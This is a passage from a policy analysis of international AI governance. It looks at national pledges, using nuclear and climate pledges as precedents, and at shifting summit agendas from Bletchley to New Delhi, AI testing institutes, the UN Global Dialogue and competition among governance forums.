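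| Let an outside body test major models before release | Share of models tested, and days of access | The testing body | Access can be shallow |
| Protect model weights to a named standard | Companies that pass an audit | Auditors | Details have to stay secret |
| Report serious incidents within a set time | Reports, and hours of delay | The government that receives them | Few reports can mean few accidents or poor reporting |
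| Fund a government testing institute | Staff and budget | Parliaments and auditors | Spending doesn't guarantee results |
| Register very large training runs | Runs above a threshold of computing power | Regulators with access to data centre records | Better methods make the threshold outdated |

Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to a physical quantity such as kilograms of uranium. Developers know how much they use, and the EU's AI Act already treats training above 10²⁵ operations as a sign that a model may pose severe risks. But a company can get more capability from the same amount of computing every year, so the number of operations is a less reliable measure of danger than the amount of uranium.

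Another advantage of the nuclear pledges was that many were hard to undo. Once Ukraine's uranium had left the country, no later government could easily get it back. By contrast, a company can quickly rewrite its AI safety framework, and a government can close a testing institute in its next budget. Those making AI pledges would therefore need to report on them at every summit, not only when they first fulfill them.

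Tobey's distinction between safety measures that help a country acting alone and those that put it behind its rivals also applies to AI promises. A company that protects its model weights better gains something even if its competitors don't, because thieves can't hand its work to a rival. A government that funds a testing institute learns about models that its own citizens use. These promises resemble the nuclear pledges, and repeated summits might well speed them up. A promise to delay a dangerous model is more like a carbon target. Judging by the climate record, governments and companies would probably submit such promises on time, or nearly, and offer what they were already planning.

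### Whether AI can wait for 21 conferences

Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, objects that AI moves much too fast for a process like the climate talks. Governments needed 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and its targets aren't even binding.

The method itself takes less time than the 21 climate conferences suggest. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets, at only the third conference. The delay came from a dispute over whether China and other developing countries should have targets too. Even before Kyoto, the US Senate had made clear that it wouldn't accept a treaty without such targets. Negotiators eventually avoided the dispute by letting every country write its own pledge, and they reached the Paris Agreement six years after Copenhagen. The nuclear summits used national pledges from the start and produced 60 at the first meeting. A series of AI summits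 could also start with national pledges, and it would need far fewer participants.

This answers the objection about speed of agreement but not the one about results. After 31 conferences, Climate Action Tracker still finds global emissions rising. A five-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI. Five years ago ChatGPT didn't exist, so a pledge from then would probably not have covered most of what now worries governments. Yearly pledges would fit the summits better, but climate ministries struggle to file on time even with five years' notice. (An AI pledge could be a page long, whereas a climate plan covers a whole economy, so the comparison may be too gloomy.)

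Perlo recommends that leaders start discussing binding agreements immediately and prepare a text for when severe risks become concrete. Governments could do this alongside national pledges, which would cover what each party can usefully do alone. The text would cover joint promises, such as a pause. Perlo wanted the work to begin at the summit after Paris, but governments didn't take it up when they met in New Delhi a year later.

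## How hosts, agendas and work between summits shape results

No rule required India to put Perlo's proposal, or anything else left over from Paris, on the agenda in New Delhi. The host controls the agenda, so it decides whether anyone will ask about the last summit's promises. It also chooses which texts the United States and China must either accept or refuse, though it can't make them accept one.

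### From severe risks to access

Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* calls Britain's Bletchley summit "intimate and deliberately invite-only". The summit's main subject was severe risks from frontier models. South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with Britain, kept that subject and added innovation and inclusion. France called its meeting an "action" summit and opened separate tracks on topics such as the future of work. India chose development and access, under the slogan "Welfare for all, Happiness of all".

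France had planned its tracks before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the wider agenda can't have been a response to the new American administration. The administration probably helps explain why severe risks then disappeared, because a host that wanted an American endorsement in 2026 had good reason to leave them out.

The declaration from India's summit left out dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments, though the government knew about both. In a foreword to the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published about two weeks before the summit, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had named them among the practical ways to reduce serious failures.

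Even a summit's date can affect who takes part. The New Delhi summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, and *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) describes China as "all but absent". IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that China did send a delegation under a vice minister, and it still endorsed the declaration. The timing would have mattered more if India had wanted to negotiate something difficult with Chinese officials that week.

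### Have the summits become trade fairs?

Perrigo writes that the New Delhi summit, like the one in Paris, "functioned as much as a trade fair" as a place for diplomacy. More than 250,000 people registered for the New Delhi summit, which included an exhibition. The Indian conglomerate Reliance promised $110 billion there over seven years, and its rival Adani $100 billion by 2035. In Paris, the European Commission had announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, on top of Macron's €109 billion for France.

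These figures don't show that the summits caused the investment. Companies build data centres where they can get electricity, chips and customers, and plan them long before a summit. The largest item in the French total, an Emirati promise of €30 to €50 billion, came out of a state visit a few days before the Paris summit opened. The totals also combine plans that cover different periods, and companies could still shrink or cancel many of those plans.

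A more serious worry is that a host seeking money from AI companies will hesitate to ask them for anything unwelcome. Perrigo says the executives in New Delhi were focused on making deals and talked mostly about India's potential. Some also gave warnings. Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, but nothing on the official agenda required anyone to respond.

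Commercial interests don't always have this effect. South Korea is home to Samsung and Naver, and both companies signed the Seoul summit's safety commitments, the most specific that any AI summit has produced. The American position better explains what was missing in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Given that position, a summit without an exhibition would be unlikely to have produced limits on frontier models either.

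### The hosts' case for a longer guest list

Vaishnaw wrote in his foreword that for India and other developing countries, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and fair access to data and computing power is essential. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers don't control how the world governs AI.

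The imbalance they complain about is real. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People there can still lose jobs to AI or suffer cyberattacks that use it, and they may have to rely on models that nobody has tested properly in their languages.

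Inviting more governments also changes a summit's agenda, whoever hosts it. Before the UN's AI meeting in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If this pattern holds at summits, a host that invites a hundred governments will face pressure to discuss access even if it would rather discuss catastrophic risks.

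Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Perrigo that so few countries develop frontier systems that "you don't really need much of the rest of the world". That is mostly right about limits on frontier models, but many governments need to take part in preparing banks and hospitals for AI-assisted attacks, or in testing models in Hausa or Bengali. The difficulty is that governments have been trying to do both kinds of work at one summit, with one text and one group of leaders.

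### What carries on between summits

Some of the most useful work of the AI summit series happens between summits. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition just before Paris and the second just before New Delhi. The writers evidently treat the summits as deadlines, but they also published two updates between the full editions because the technology was moving so fast.

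The assessment can be published without consensus because of how it is written. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on drafts, but the writing team had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. The United States had backed the 2025 edition. According to Bengio, it commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but then declined to support it. The report was published anyway, and China remained on the advisory panel.

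Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise with the most capable systems. They dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's scientific panel. The work still depends heavily on Britain, a former host, since nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat belong to the country's AI Security Institute.

That institute dates from November 2023, but it grew out of a taskforce the British government had set up earlier that year, so the Bletchley summit probably did more to speed up and enlarge it than to create it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. But it has no legal power to demand access to the models and depends on the companies' goodwill.

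In 2026, British testing of new American models also depended on Washington's goodwill. According to press reports relayed by Linford (2026) in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*, the US government asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute, but had dropped the request by mid-October. The testing plan from Bletchley hadn't prevented the request. On 13 October, without a summit, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that covers coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

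The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models, but put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of it. Tanner and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether the institute's tests will be connected to that system.

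At the Seoul summit, governments said they wanted their institutes to work together, and they launched a network that November. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members met in Seoul in July 2026 and have a first document on best practice (AI Security Institute, 2026). The United States is still a member, perhaps because it finds measurement easier to accept than joint conclusions about risk.

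| Work between summits | Start | Did it depend on a summit? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned November 2023 | Yes, though a UN panel later took up similar work | Second edition out, without American support |
| British institute | November 2023 | Partly; a taskforce already existed | Active, with no legal right to test models |
| American institute | Announced November 2023 | Its timing probably did | Renamed; agreements with five developers |
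| Network of institutes | November 2024 | Partly; governments declared the aim in Seoul | Ten members; first document on best practice |

The assessment is the clearest case of a summit making something happen sooner. The UN panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, presented its first report in July 2026, more than two years after the interim report that came out of Bletchley. Without Bletchley, governments might have had no joint scientific account of frontier AI until then.

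### Proposals to make the series more permanent

India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the hosts for 2026 to 2028, are all outside the network of institutes. The countries that set the summit agenda are therefore now largely different from those that know most about testing frontier models. Velasco and colleagues had already pointed out in January 2025 that future hosts might know less about advanced AI than the early ones.

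They proposed splitting each summit into two tracks. Countries with strong AI capabilities would meet the leading companies on one track, to work on the most capable systems. Many more countries would join the other, where the host would set an agenda on how AI can serve the public. They had three further ideas for holding the series together:

- **A lasting secretariat.** A small core team would stay on from one summit to the next, and each host would add its own staff.
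- **A shared agenda.** The past, current and next hosts would coordinate, while the countries on the advanced AI track would keep a plan covering several years.
- **Technical meetings between summits.** Ministers and experts would check progress on earlier promises and prepare the next ones.

In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues again argue for all four, because the series still runs as informally as before. Their original memo also proposed that the countries with advanced AI elect hosts two years ahead. Hosts have now been announced through 2028, but those countries didn't elect them.

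Coordination between hosts may achieve less than its proponents hope. Britain helped to run the Seoul summit and India co-chaired the one in Paris, so each host already had some contact with its successor, but the agenda still changed every time. The proposal would also leave each host with the final say over its own summit's results. A secretariat could remind Switzerland that six companies never published their safety frameworks, but Switzerland could still decline to raise the matter.

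The two tracks address the right problem, since they would let a host discuss access without dropping severe risks from the agenda. But most governments would be in the less powerful track, which is what Parmelin warned against. The advanced AI track would also have little purpose without the United States, and an administration that rejects global governance of AI may not want to join.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024) criticised summit "pageantry" and the competition among governments to lead on AI rules, and called for concrete action instead of more high-level declarations. Velasco and colleagues view summits more favourably, and people who had organised earlier ones took part in the workshop behind their memo. Their bidding system might encourage pageantry, since countries would have to compete to host. The technical meetings would do more to address the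 criticism, because an official who has to report on last year's promise can't easily present it as new.

An outside group can do some of this work without any government's agreement. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society, says in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* that it will track progress on past and future summit commitments.

### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

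The UN General Assembly created its Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025 and opened it to all 193 member states, so no host government picks the guests. The resolution set the first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to its text in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Assembly's president appoints two ambassadors to chair each meeting. The Dialogue doesn't cover military uses of AI, so it doesn't compete with the talks on autonomous weapons.

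Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at a lower level, sending a White House adviser who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption.

The main written result was a summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging: AI has both promise and risks, countries have very unequal access to it, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. Few if any governments would disagree with these points. The chairs were describing what they had heard, so no delegation had to accept the wording, and there was no declaration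 for delegations to reject.

There was therefore no agreement to assess with the questions applied to the other cases. Those questions may be too strict a test for a first meeting whose purpose was discussion. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private debate among officials and experts later that month, in which several took a positive view of what they saw as a mixed result. More than one saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found it abstract and couldn't see where it would lead.

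The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, whereas the scientific panel has a three-year term. Governments could extend the Dialogue at a review of the UN's wider digital agreement, which will take place at about the same time. The end of the mandate could act as a deadline, but only for countries that want the Dialogue to continue and try to show its value before then.

### What is settled about the next meetings

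The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The next AI summit follows seven weeks later, on 21 and 22 June, in the Geneva conference centre that the UN used in 2026.

Switzerland has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory until 2025, to help shape the summit and recruit participants. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. This makes safety an official aim again, but the wording is broad enough to cover almost anything. In February, Parmelin said the summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted rules. The August announcement doesn't mention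 international law or name any specific commitment for the summit to produce or review.

The UAE will host in 2028, and Japan has expressed interest in a later summit, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. Switzerland plans to work with the UAE on the Geneva meeting, a modest version of the coordination between hosts that Velasco and colleagues recommend.

### Several forums or the weakest one

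Governments now discuss AI in many places besides the Dialogue and the summit. The G7 met in mid-June 2026, with AI executives at the leaders' lunch. Later that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington favouring AI growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization.

When there are several forums, one government can't block all the work. The institutes have continued to compare test methods while summit declarations became less substantive. Small groups can also move faster on technical matters, as New York and California have done by coordinating their definitions of an AI incident.

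The obvious drawback is repetition. G7 leaders adopted a declaration on protecting children online in June, the UN Secretary-General proposed a child safety pledge in July, and the Dialogue's chairs listed child protection among their points of convergence. A repeated promise is useful if it adds a country, a date or a way of checking, but otherwise it just gives officials another result to announce. Forums can also neglect their own earlier work. In May, G7 ministers updated a scheme for companies to report on AI risks, but the leaders' texts a month later didn't mention it. Attending so many meetings is hardest for small countries, and in one week of July three large UN-linked meetings on digital subjects overlapped in Geneva.

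A government can also choose the forum that requires the least change. Suppose a government values membership of a recognised AI body at 4, and joins the only such body even though it requires changes the government counts as a loss of 3. If a rival body offers the same standing for changes counted as a loss of 1, the government gains more by joining that body instead, and the amount it has to change falls by two-thirds. This happens only if one membership can replace the other. If the bodies do different things, the government has a reason to join both.

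The record so far looks more like the second situation for some governments. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI and chip supply chains, in June 2026. In September, the EU and twenty countries asked the UN for an AI watchdog that could verify compliance (Linford, 2026, *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*). The US and China weren't among them, and OpenAI was promoting a rival, American-led set of rules.

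The US has been more selective. It declined to support the scientific assessment, stayed in the network of institutes and endorsed the mild text in New Delhi. This fits the idea of choosing the weakest forum, but it doesn't show that the US would have joined a stricter one if the easier ones had been closed. It would more likely have stayed out altogether. Easy forums are a greater danger with governments that could accept real obligations but would rather avoid them, because these forums let them look cooperative while committing to little.

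Britain will soon hold the G20 presidency. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that it should use the role to seek global guardrails against losing control of powerful AI, with the US and China on board. Both countries are already in the G20, which gives the idea an advantage over a UN watchdog that neither has asked for. Britain could build on the Seoul commitments and ask governments to report on what became of them. A new set of principles would give companies and governments one more text to choose from.
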